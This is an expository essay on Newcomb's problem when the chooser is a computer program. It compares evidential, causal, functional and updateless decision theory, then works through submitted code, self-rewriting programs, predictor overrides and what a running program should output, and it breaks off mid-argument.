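# Newcomb's problem when the chooser is a computer program

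## Newcomb's problem and what changes when the chooser is a program

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The chooser faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Some time earlier a predictor, Omega, examined the chooser and predicted the choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except what Omega predicted, and has good evidence that Omega is seldom wrong. There are four possible outcomes:

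| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. It became widely known through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Gardner gave one 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, over to Nozick, who had by then read more than 650 pages of readers' letters. In that column, the predictor is a Being, perhaps a graduate student from another planet, who measures the state of people's brains before predicting their choices. If the Being predicts that someone will choose at random, it leaves the box empty. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. The other 22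 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory.

### Two ways to count the money

Most one-boxers argue for taking one box because people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the million is either already in the opaque box or not, and that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way. Each argument rests on a theory of rational choice.

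Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the chooser to take the act with the highest expected value, conditional on choosing that act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

A is an act, and S ranges over the possible states of the world, here "box full" and "box empty". u(A, S) is the chooser's utility from doing A in state S, measured in dollars, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the chooser does A.

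Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the chooser to take the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out. David Lewis's version of 1981 is easy to apply to two boxes:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on the act. Only two matter in Newcomb's problem. In one the box contains the million and in the other it is empty, regardless of what the chooser takes. The whole disagreement arises because the probability P(K) is not conditioned on the act.

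Write R for Omega's accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the choice, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The statistician Radford Neal goes through the sums at R = 0.9. As Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, has it, EDT gives:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, and by a wide margin. It would do so with a far worse predictor. One-boxing has the higher value whenever

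R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000, so the condition is R × 2,000,000 > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. Omega needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, because the million at stake is a thousand times the guaranteed sum. If the opaque box could hold only ten times what the transparent one holds, the threshold would rise to 0.55. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated the 0.5005 figure themselves and thought no puzzle remained. Nozick had supposed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

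For CDT, let p be the chooser's probability that the million is in the box. Taking a box cannot move the money, so the same p goes into both lines:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 for every p. If R = 0.9 and the chooser thinks the box is as likely full as empty, the comparison is $500,000 for one-boxing against $501,000 for two-boxing. R isn't in either line. It may affect how confident the chooser is that the box is full, but that confidence cancels when one line is subtracted from the other, so CDT recommends two-boxing at every accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel for the view that the case for two-boxing holds even when the prediction is certain to be correct.

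Nozick used an example about a gene to explain why someone might ignore so strong a correlation. A man may have inherited a fatal disease along with a tendency towards scholarship, and he is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball. He would rather be an academic. If he picks baseball because academics of his parentage tend to die young, he makes a mistake, since his choice of career does not affect his genes. Two-boxers think one-boxing is the same mistake. One-boxers reply that two-boxers keep ending up with only a thousand dollars. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the two-boxers' answer, which is that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. On this view, the one-boxers who got a million had better options than the two-boxers did, and did slightly less well than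 those options allowed.

### What a program is, and why its output repeats

None of this depends on how Omega predicts the choice. Descriptions of the problem with a human chooser usually leave the method vague or attribute it to an alien, but the method can be specified when the chooser is a computer program.

A program is a finite list of instructions, called its code, that a computer carries out one at a time. The input is the data that the program receives from outside. The state at a given moment consists of the values in the computer's memory and the place it has reached in the code. In each step, the computer carries out one instruction, which turns the current state into the next one. The output is what the program returns when it stops.

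Here is a very small chooser. Its input, x, is the number of dollars in the transparent box.

1. Multiply x by 100 and store the result as y.
2. If y is less than 1,000,000, output "one box" and stop.
3. Output "both boxes" and stop.

Given x = 1,000, the program stores y = 100,000. Because y is less than a million, it outputs "one box" after two steps. Given x = 20,000, it stores y = 2,000,000, which is not less than a million, so it skips the second instruction's output and gives "both boxes" after three steps.

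A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every input the program might receive (or a probability for each action, if the program uses random bits). This program's policy is to one-box whenever the transparent box holds less than $10,000. Another programmer could leave out the multiplication and compare x with 10,000 directly. The code would be different and the run shorter, but the policy would be the same. Omega's payment depends only on the policy's output for the one input the program actually gets.

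If the same code runs twice on the same input, with no random bits, both runs begin in the same state. That state determines which instruction comes next and what it does, so after one step the two runs are again in the same state. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so both runs produce the same output, however long the program is.

"Input" here has to cover everything from outside that can affect the run. If the program reads a clock or takes a picture from a camera, the time and the picture are inputs, and two runs that differ in them may differ in their output. The hardware also has to work properly.

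With that granted, asking what the program will choose is the same as asking what its code returns on this input. The answer is fixed before the game starts, and anyone with the code, the input and enough computing time can find it by carrying out the steps. People are harder to predict. Neal describes how a predictor could sort people into categories, by education or medical history for example, and go by how often each category has one-boxed in the past. These predictions could be accurate enough to be useful, but nowhere near certain. He thinks near-perfect prediction of a person would require a detailed simulation of that person's thoughts, and nobody knows whether the necessary measurements are possible even in principle. A digital computer is built so that its state can be copied exactly, so Omega could run a copy of the chooser on a faster machine, in the same artificial surroundings,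 and get the answer first.

Nozick noted in Gardner's column that determinism does not entail predictability, because events might follow laws that no procedure can compute. Each step of a program can be computed, because the law it follows is its own list of instructions. A program can still be hard to predict because it may take an enormous number of steps, and some programs never stop.

Some of Gardner's readers planned to sincerely decide on one box while Omega was gathering its data, then change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit. His point is almost trivial when the chooser is a program, because a last-minute change of mind is just another instruction in the code, and a predictor that reads the code reads that instruction too.

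### Three kinds of chooser

"The chooser is a program" can describe quite different situations, and what it is rational to do may depend on which one is meant.

Suppose a person, the author, writes or selects a program and submits it to Omega. Omega reads the code, works out what it will output, and fills the boxes. The program then runs, and the author collects the money. The author makes the choice before Omega makes its prediction. Omega can inspect all the code and knows the input, so it doesn't need to know anything about the author. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's readers, claimed that Newcomb's original problem is equivalent to one in which the human moves first and openly. This begs the question against two-boxers in the original problem, but the author of a submitted program does move first and openly. A commenter named Boaz proposed much the same picture on a blog post by the computer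 scientist Scott Aaronson, saying that a person's free will lies in choosing which circuit to run, but the circuit then goes to the predictor. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, called this a very nice way to put it. Game theorists study a related case called program equilibrium. LaVictoire (2014) describes it for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. The players submit programs that can read each other's code.

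A running program, unlike its author, makes its choice after the boxes are filled. It is already running, and was possibly written by somebody who never thought about Newcomb's problem, when Omega reads its code and memory, predicts its choice, and fills the boxes. Only then does the program receive a description of the situation and compute an output. The program is the chooser in the sense that its computation settles which boxes it takes, so asking what it should choose means asking what a rational program would output at that point. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the same post, wrote that at the point of choice one is better off opening both boxes, while just before the predictor collects its last data one is better off being the sort of person who will open only one. Aaronson replied that the problem is odd because it treats those two moments as identical. With code, the moments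 are visibly separate, since the author acts at the earlier one and the running program at the later one.

An upload is a person whose mind runs as a program on a computer. The uploaded person deliberates and chooses after Omega has filled the boxes, as anyone would. Omega can inspect the stored state of the mind and the code that updates it, but may not understand what it reads, just as a surgeon could not tell from a complete wiring diagram of a brain what the patient is about to decide. Omega may therefore have to run a copy to see what it chooses. Omega also needs to control the surroundings. Neal requires the environment to be artificial too, with no video feed from the outside world, for instance. The copy might itself be conscious, which is a concern for the uploaded person that does not arise for the three-line program.

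### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

Neal regards the digital version as interesting but separate from the standard problem, and his list of conditions for the standard problem begins with the requirement that the choosers be human. He says it is not clear that an artificial intelligence and a human should decide alike. Even asking may require first settling whether a program and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical surroundings, are two conscious beings or one. That concern has some relevance to uploaded minds, but very little to a program that compares a number with a million.

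A better reason for caution comes from another of his conditions, that nothing the chooser knows may change the probability that Omega is right, given the act chosen. People satisfy this fairly easily because they cannot look up their own brain states. But a program might have its own code as input and enough computing time to work out what Omega must have concluded from it. It would then know what is in the opaque box before choosing, and EDT's calculations at R = 0.9 would no longer apply to it.

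The website Constructor Theory also distinguishes between an automaton and a person, but on different grounds. It argues that there is no paradox if the chooser is an automaton and the simulation is perfect, because the automaton and its simulated copy reason alike and both open one box. It defines a person with free will as someone able to create new knowledge in making the choice, and says nobody can have that knowledge before it exists. However, it denies that this rules out a perfect predictor.

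A program faces the same payoffs as a person, and the theories conflict in the same way, as long as the program cannot work out the prediction itself. Once Omega has filled the boxes, a running program gets $1,000 more by outputting "both boxes", whatever Omega predicted. But if Omega has read the code correctly, every program that outputs "both boxes" gets $1,000.

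## Choosing a program to hand to Omega

The author's position is the easiest one to analyse. Suppose that Omega reads the submitted code without error, and that the author knows the rules and wants only the money. The payoffs are then:

| Program submitted | Opaque box | Author receives |
|---|---|---|
| outputs "one box" | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| outputs "both boxes" | empty | $1,000 |

The other two outcomes of Newcomb's problem, $0 and $1,001,000, each require a mistaken prediction, so they cannot occur here.

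### Why CDT and EDT agree about the submission

The act to evaluate is now submitting code, which happens before the prediction. EDT needs no new reasoning for this. If the author submits one-boxing code, the box is full with probability 1 and the expected value is $1,000,000. If the author submits two-boxing code, that probability is 0 and the expected value is $1,000.

CDT arrives at the same figures. In the original problem it uses one probability p of a full box for both acts, but the author has no such p to work with, since Omega has not yet touched the box. What happens to the box is an effect of the submission:

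1. The author hands over the code.
2. Omega reads the code and works out its output.
3. Omega fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, depending on that output.
4. The program runs and takes one box or both.
5. The author collects the money.

Each step causes the next, and nothing runs backwards in time. In the terms of Lewis's formula, the author is certain of a single dependency hypothesis, on which one-boxing code leads to a full box and two-boxing code to an empty one. Therefore

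U(submit one-boxing code) = 1,000,000

U(submit two-boxing code) = 1,000

The argument that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains works only if the act doesn't affect the contents. It therefore doesn't apply to submitting a program, because the program determines what Omega puts in the box.

Omega doesn't have to be perfect for a CDT author to prefer one-boxing code. If it misreads one program in ten, the author expects $900,000 from one-boxing code and $101,000 from two-boxing code, the same values that EDT gives in the original problem at R = 0.9. Omega's accuracy affects CDT's expected values here because the choice of program causes the prediction. One-boxing code has the higher expected value when accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for EDT in the original problem.

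Two-boxers accept all this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one-boxer, notes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that even causal decision theorists think people should precommit to one box if they can, because doing so before Omega examines them causes it to fill the box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls the point uncontroversial. According to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), the best policy *ex ante*, meaning before the chooser enters the problem, is to one-box, so CDT's advice in the original problem is suboptimal from that standpoint.

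### Three versions, from code to keyboard

If everyone agrees on what the program's author should do, perhaps that agreement can be extended to a person standing in front of the boxes. One essay tries to do this in stages, numbered like software releases, to reconcile one-boxers and two-boxers.

In version 2.0 a human programmer takes Omega's place. Nobody needs an alien to read a short program, and this reader makes no mistakes. The best submission is one line long:

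```
return "one box"
```

In version 3.0 the program faces a series of rounds. In some of them the reader fills the opaque box according to what the code will do, and in the others the contents are random. The program receives a true-or-false input that tells it which kind of round it is in. (The essay names this input "RetroCausality", although nothing in the set-up involves backward causation.) The best program uses it:

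```
if contents_depend_on_prediction:
    return "one box"
else:
    return "both boxes"
```

To see what the input is worth, take ten rounds, five of each kind, and let the random rounds fill the box half the time. There are four policies without random bits, and their expected earnings are:

| In predicted rounds | In random rounds | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| one box | both boxes | $7,505,000 |
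| one box | one box | $7,500,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $2,510,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $2,505,000 |

A program without the input would have to do the same thing in every round. It gains $999,000 by one-boxing in a predicted round and loses $1,000 in a random round, so it should one-box if more than one round in a thousand is predicted.

Version 4.0 puts the author back in the chair. A virus has hit the organisers' computers and they cannot run anything. They take the code anyway, and ask the author to sit at a screen that shows the true-or-false value for each round and to press a key for one box or for both. The reader checks every key press against the code. If any press differs from what the code would have output, the author has to start again from the beginning. The best code is the same as in version 3.0, and the author's instructions are simple:

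```
read the value on the screen
press the key for whatever the submitted code returns on that value
```

The essay is right that one-boxers and two-boxers would agree here too, but they would agree because of the check. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes both boxes keeps what is in them. In version 4.0, someone who submits one-boxing code and then presses "both boxes" in a predicted round gets a restart instead of an extra $1,000. A causal decision theorist at the keyboard therefore presses "one box", even with the boxes already full, because the other key has worse effects. Without the check, the same theorist would press "both boxes" and expect to gain $1,000. So version 4.0 doesn't extend the agreement about submitted programs to ordinary human choosers, because the person at the keyboard is only standing in for a computer.

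### Trying to get $1,001,000

Some authors will want the million and the thousand as well. The obvious trick is code that gives one answer in conversation and another in front of the boxes:

```
if someone asks what you would do in Newcomb's problem:
    return "one box"
if you are facing Newcomb's problem:
    return "both boxes"
```

This would fool an examiner who only interviewed the program. Omega reads both branches, sees that the second one applies to the input that matters, and leaves the box empty. Code that checks the clock, returning "one box" on every day before the payout and "both boxes" on the day itself, would do no better. An examiner who ran the program a day early would get the wrong answer, but Omega knows that the date is an input and works out what the code does on payout day. Misleading comments and variable names don't help either, because the computer ignores their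 meaning when it runs the code. A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rules out a last-minute change of mind for the same reason: Omega will have read whatever instruction makes the program take both boxes.

That argument assumes that everything affecting the choice is in the code. Suppose the program's only instruction is to return the contents of a file, which the author can edit until the last minute. Omega can tell from the code that the output depends on the file, but to predict the output it has to predict what the author will put there. Or suppose the author can stop the program after Omega has filled the boxes and take both by hand. Omega couldn't learn this from reading the code.

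An author who has an override that Omega doesn't know about should use it. Omega fills the box because the code one-boxes, and the author then takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make a similar point about a Prisoner's Dilemma between a program and its exact copy. Someone who can change one program after the copying but before it acts should follow CDT and make it defect. But someone writing the code that both copies will run should not make it follow CDT, because both copies would then defect and do worse than if they had cooperated.

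If Omega does take the override into account, it must also predict the author's later decision. An author who follows CDT will override the program once Omega has set up the boxes. Omega foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the author gets only $1,000 despite having submitted a one-boxing program. Without the override, the author would get $1,000,000. Such an author would therefore benefit from destroying the password before submitting the program, even if doing so cost up to $999,000.

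What the author should do therefore depends on what Omega bases its prediction on:

| Omega's prediction is based on | Author's best plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the author's word | promise to take one box, then take both | $1,001,000 |
| the code, which nobody can override | submit one-boxing code | $1,000,000 |
| the code, ignoring an override that the author has | submit one-boxing code, then take both | $1,001,000 |
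| the code and the author's later conduct | submit one-boxing code and give up the override first | $1,000,000 |

The essay with the numbered versions gives a human counterpart to the third row. Omega scans a person's brain, but its equipment for detecting outside influences is broken, so the prediction covers only what the person would have done alone. The person hands the decision to two friends, a one-boxer and a two-boxer. Both friends say to take both boxes, because their advice could not have affected the prediction.

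### Choosing a character before the prediction

Philosophers discussed the earlier choice long before anyone put it in terms of code. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considers players who can shape their own characters before the game. If the predictor is infallible, they should become people who take one box. If the predictor can make mistakes that a player can exploit, Mackie says they should, if this is possible, become people who seem to be one-boxers, and perhaps even sincerely intend at first to take one box, but who take both at the last minute. This is impossible for a program that nobody can override and whose reader makes no mistakes. If the game is repeated, Mackie's player must also seem each time to have reformed and given up taking both boxes. A program couldn't use its record to disguise itself, because Omega reads the code itself.

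Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped to found causal decision theory, held in 1978 that a rational agent with the opportunity should adopt the disposition to take only the opaque box. The disposition has to be stable enough that the agent takes one box when the time comes. People may find this hard, because resolving on Monday to leave $1,000 behind on Friday doesn't guarantee that they will do it. A programmer doesn't have this difficulty, because the computer carries out on Friday the same instruction that Omega reads on Monday.

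Simon Burgess divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered its information. In the first stage people can influence the prediction, so they should commit themselves to one-boxing. In the second they should take both boxes. He thinks the second-stage advice hardly matters in practice, because nearly all the money depends on the first stage. He isn't recommending that players trick the predictor, which he allows may foresee what they will think in the second stage. A player who reaches the second stage without a commitment will therefore probably leave with $1,000.

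*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) compares the problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. The payment comes before the afternoon, so by then there is no reason to drink. Burgess argues that in both problems there can be a reason to intend an act without a reason to perform it. People find it difficult to form an intention they expect to have no reason to carry out. A programmer avoids this difficulty, because typing "one box" into a program doesn't require believing that the program will have a reason to take one box.

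### Programs that rewrite themselves

A program that can edit its own code can itself choose the code that Omega receives. Yudkowsky claims that if an AI that two-boxes considers in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem, it will modify itself to one-box. Access to its own source code gives it an easy way to precommit.

A CDT program will rewrite itself as a one-boxer if it learns about Omega's prediction early enough. Suppose the program learns at seven o'clock that Omega will read its code at eight. If it leaves its code alone, Omega will predict two-boxing and the program will get $1,000. If it rewrites itself to one-box, Omega will predict one-boxing and the program will get $1,000,000. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes Omega to predict one-boxing.

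Now suppose that Omega read the code at six. Nothing the program does at seven can affect what is in the box, so according to CDT it has no reason to give up the extra $1,000. Omega may well have foreseen everything the program would do at seven, including any rewriting, but this makes no difference to CDT because the rewriting still doesn't cause the prediction. The program therefore still takes both boxes with this Omega and gets $1,000.

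Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes the same division for a CDT agent that writes the code of a new agent:

```
if Omega's prediction came from examining this code:
    return "one box"
if Omega's prediction came from examining the author beforehand:
    return "both boxes"
```

The second condition matters because the agreement between CDT and EDT depends on the order of events. Suppose Omega studies the author, correctly infers what the author will submit, and fills the boxes before the code exists. The author is then in the same position as the chooser in the original problem, and the two theories disagree again. An EDT author would still submit one-boxing code and receive the million, while a CDT author would submit two-boxing code and receive $1,000.

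A program may also expect problems of this kind without knowing their exact form. Yudkowsky thinks it would then have to turn itself into an agent whose disposition generally does well in them. Schwarz objects that how well a disposition does depends on which problems come up. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only if it has worked out that the chooser would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. The choice made in the Revenge itself doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, so everyone should take both boxes there. But those who would one-box in Newcomb's problem then get $1,000, while those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

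Code that can tell the two problems apart doesn't escape this, because the demon bases its payment on what the code does in the other problem. If an author must submit one program, and q is the probability that it will face Newcomb's problem and not the Revenge, the best choice is between

One-box in Newcomb's problem: q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

Two-box in Newcomb's problem: q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,001,000

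The first is larger when q is above roughly 0.50025. A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that vengeful demons are rare, whereas Newcomb's problem resembles everyday cases of trust, where people give power to those they judge unlikely to abuse it. If so, q is high and one-boxing code is the right choice. But how often each problem occurs is an empirical question, and decision theory can't answer it for a program's author who doesn't know which problem the program will face.

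### Is the dispute only about where the decision falls?

The essay with the numbered versions concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers don't really disagree about what to do, at least when the predictor is perfect. It proposes that an agent whose remaining actions are all completely determined no longer makes decisions and should count as part of the environment. Picking up the boxes then only carries out an earlier decision. A person made that decision the last time they thought about some problem of this sort before Omega's scan. Asking what a program should do is meaningless, because it will do whatever its author designed it to do.

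People do seem to imagine different moments when they think about the problem. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were following EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasons would also support taking one box if both boxes were transparent, although EDT recommends taking both in that case. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. This was only one class, but the students seem to have reasoned more like someone choosing a program than like someone looking at two boxes. Schwarz also agrees with the essay that people who have bound themselves in advance are carrying out a plan when they reach the boxes, not making a decision.

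The rule itself is harder to accept because it sets no limit on how far back the decision moves. If physical laws determine what the program's author types, the submission was also fixed earlier, and by the same rule the author made no decision either. The essay traces the decision back only to the person's last thoughts before the scan, but something could have determined those as well.

A deterministic program can still choose in a useful sense. A chess program is deterministic, and it finds its move by comparing the positions that different moves would lead to. Its programmer needs to know how it should compare them. Someone writing a program to handle unfamiliar decisions also needs to know how it should compare its options, so it is useful to ask what the program should do even though its code determines what it will do.

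The restriction to perfect prediction is harder to defend. The essay justifies it by saying that Omega's accuracy can be as close to certainty as one likes without changing the nature of the problem. Suppose Omega is right about people 99% of the time, and their actions are not completely determined when it makes its prediction. The rule now allows them to make a decision in front of the boxes, and EDT still recommends taking one box while CDT still recommends taking both. If the nature of the problem hasn't changed, the resolution fails because it doesn't settle this disagreement.

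### A chooser with no earlier choice

Some programs had no chance to rewrite themselves before Omega read their code, and their programmers never thought about predictors. Even if everyone agrees on what the programmer should have written, such a program cannot act on that advice and still has to output a choice.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, says that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take when they chose. He cites Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational choosers will end up richer. One can consistently hold this and also advise becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made, as Gibbard and Harper did.

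Newcomb's problem is one of many cases that raise the question of whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt. The philosopher David Gauthier held that it is. In his early statements of the view, it is rational for people to act on a disposition if they acquired it because they reasonably believed it would make their lives go better. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers with the example of threats. If others can tell when we are bluffing, it may be in our interests to be disposed to carry out our threats, but it would not follow that carrying one out is rational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adds a cruder case, in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rationality exceeds some minimum. It would be good to fall below that minimum, but that would not make the resulting thoughts rational.

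Yudkowsky doesn't accept that Omega is like this demon. Omega pays for a predicted choice, whatever reasoning produced it, so a program loses nothing by being rational unless rationality requires it to take both boxes. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), he and Nate Soares later developed a theory that recommends one-boxing even to a program that never had an earlier choice.

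## What the program should output once it is running

Functional decision theory and CDT differ on what a program should output if nobody prepared it for the problem. Omega has already filled the boxes, and the program must now output "one box" or "both boxes". Assume the program can weigh up unfamiliar decisions but doesn't have the computing power to work out Omega's prediction first.

### The case for taking both boxes

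CDT's argument is strongest here because Omega has already finished reading the program. The program's output will go to a machine that picks up boxes, and that machine can't change whether the opaque box contains money. Someone who could see into the box and wanted the program to earn as much as possible would hope for the output "both boxes", whether the opaque box was full or empty.

It makes no difference to this argument that Omega may have used the same code. Suppose Omega made its prediction by running a copy. That run is over, and CDT treats its result like any other past event. Soares and Fallenstein work through the sums for two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates, whatever this one does. Then

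U(cooperate) = 2p

U(defect) = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating at every p, just as two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing however likely the box is to be full. A causal decision theorist can accept that both programs would have done better if both had cooperated, and still hold that neither could have improved its own result by acting differently.

### One function, computed twice

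Under functional decision theory (FDT), p depends on which output the program is considering. The program's code and input together determine a single answer, which Omega worked out earlier and the running program is working out now. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher compares this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum himself. Neither calculation causes the other, but it makes no sense to suppose that the sum has a different answer and that only one of them would get it.

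Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory as

FDT(P, G, x) = the output a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here x is the input, P is the program's probability distribution, V is the payoff, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, and means setting one point in the graph to a chosen value, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and following the arrows to see what else changes. CDT can use the same formula with do(act = a). The point is then the physical act of taking boxes, and no arrow leads from it to Omega's prediction. In FDT the point is the output of the function, and arrows lead from it to both the act and the prediction. The formula refers to itself, but this is harmless because a program can contain a complete description of its own code.

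FDT and EDT give each output the same expected value, whether Omega reads the code perfectly or misreads some programs at random. Newcomb's problem therefore can't show how the two theories differ.

EDT and FDT give different recommendations in a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly from its code, learns whether the scandal is coming. He writes to the program, explaining his procedure and asking for $100 million, only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying the $100 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. A program that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases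 without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an expected loss of $100.2 million. A program that would refuse has an expected loss of only $0.6 million. In FDT's graph, the program's output has an arrow to the letter but none to the scandal, so FDT recommends refusing. FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because Omega's prediction depends on the function's output and isn't merely correlated with it.

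### Choosing a policy and then looking up the act

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, treats the program's output in the same way but has the program compare whole policies as if it had not yet received its input. The program then does what the best policy prescribes for the input it has. This changes nothing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the input is the same whether the box is full or empty, but it matters if both boxes are transparent, because the input then depends on whether the box is full.

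Drescher describes such a version. Omega works out what the program would do on seeing a million dollars in the large box, and puts the million there only if the program would then leave the $1,000 behind. With a perfect Omega, the four policies earn:

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| large box only | both boxes | $1,000,000 |
| large box only | large box only | $1,000,000 |
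| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 |
| both boxes | large box only | $0 |

An updateless program that sees the million therefore leaves the $1,000. Drescher defends this answer but admits that it is too counterintuitive for him to argue for decisively in a short talk. CDT and EDT both recommend taking the million and the $1,000, but a program that would take both sees the million only if Omega makes a mistake.

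Comparing policies isn't enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that selects policies but still evaluates them by their causal effects. Like the CDT program that rewrites itself, it does badly if somebody has already read its code. Omega has already read the unprepared program's code, so that program will one-box only if it also treats Omega's prediction as depending on the function it computes.

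### Does a fixed program choose anything?

Some people think the program has nothing to decide. Neal reports that Mackie called the question of what to do in Newcomb's problem "idle" if the chooser's earlier character determines the choice. Mackie softened this for cases in which character doesn't rigidly determine the choice and Omega can be wrong. That exception doesn't cover a program, because its code and input rigidly determine its output. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* also concludes that a program has nothing to decide. It extends this to people, arguing that sound advice shouldn't depend on whether the chooser is a human, a robot or an alien.

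The essay limits its claim about perfectly predictable code to "a piece of computer code, not an AI architecture". But an AI architecture is also code, and Omega can also run it on the same input. If the difference is that an AI architecture compares its options before acting, then determinism isn't what makes it pointless to ask what simple code should output.

*Good and Real* (Drescher 2006) gives the fullest defence of choice in a deterministic world, with computational models of choosing and of counterfactual reasoning. In his talk, Drescher describes a simulated creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It finds its move by comparing the options, as a chess program does, and Drescher says this process is what choosing consists of. The creature still makes a choice when the result is already determined, just as a person still adds up a list of numbers when the total is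 already determined. A creature that did nothing because it believed its future was settled would not get the fruit.

A forum discussion about programs that Omega simulates came to the same disagreement. One participant argued that if the simulation can't be wrong, the program has no choice, and asked whether a program written to print zeros chose its number. Another replied that this is only a question about words when the code always gives the same answer. It is more natural to speak of choice when a program takes in a description of a situation with a list of possible actions and returns one of them. A simple program of this kind would be:

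```
for each available action:
    work out what a program that always returns this action would have earned
return the action with the highest earnings
```

When the program is given a description of Newcomb's problem with a perfect Omega, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and returns "one box". Given a description in which Omega tossed a coin instead, it compares expected payoffs of $500,000 and $501,000 and returns "both boxes". The code is fixed but contains neither answer, so the program has to compare the options to find the right one.

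The sceptic answered that this only shows which rule is best to have, and that somebody has to settle the rule before Omega makes its prediction. Parfit's point about threats supports this objection, but the objection no longer shows that the question is pointless, because if a program can apply a good or a bad rule when it faces the boxes, we can ask which rule is correct.

Drescher goes further and claims that we sometimes have a choice about things we can't cause. In his example, a state of the universe has a certain property if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being raised a billion years later. The universe therefore had that property a billion years ago if and only if he raises his hand now. His choice doesn't change the past, but he can rely on the past matching it. In Newcomb's problem, the million dollars depends on a property of the same sort, namely whether the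 state that Omega examined leads to one-boxing.

A causal decision theorist can accept everything about the hand and still deny that relying on a match is a reason to act, since Nozick's scholar could also rely on a match between his career and his genes. Drescher needs a way to tell these cases apart, and the talk doesn't provide one. He says that a convincing argument would require a theory of what would be true if one acted differently, which he hasn't presented.

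### Supposing that fixed code does something else

Such a theory is hard to find because, if fixed code outputs "both boxes" on a fixed input, the supposition that it outputs "one box" on that input is false in the same way that 7 + 5 = 13 is false.

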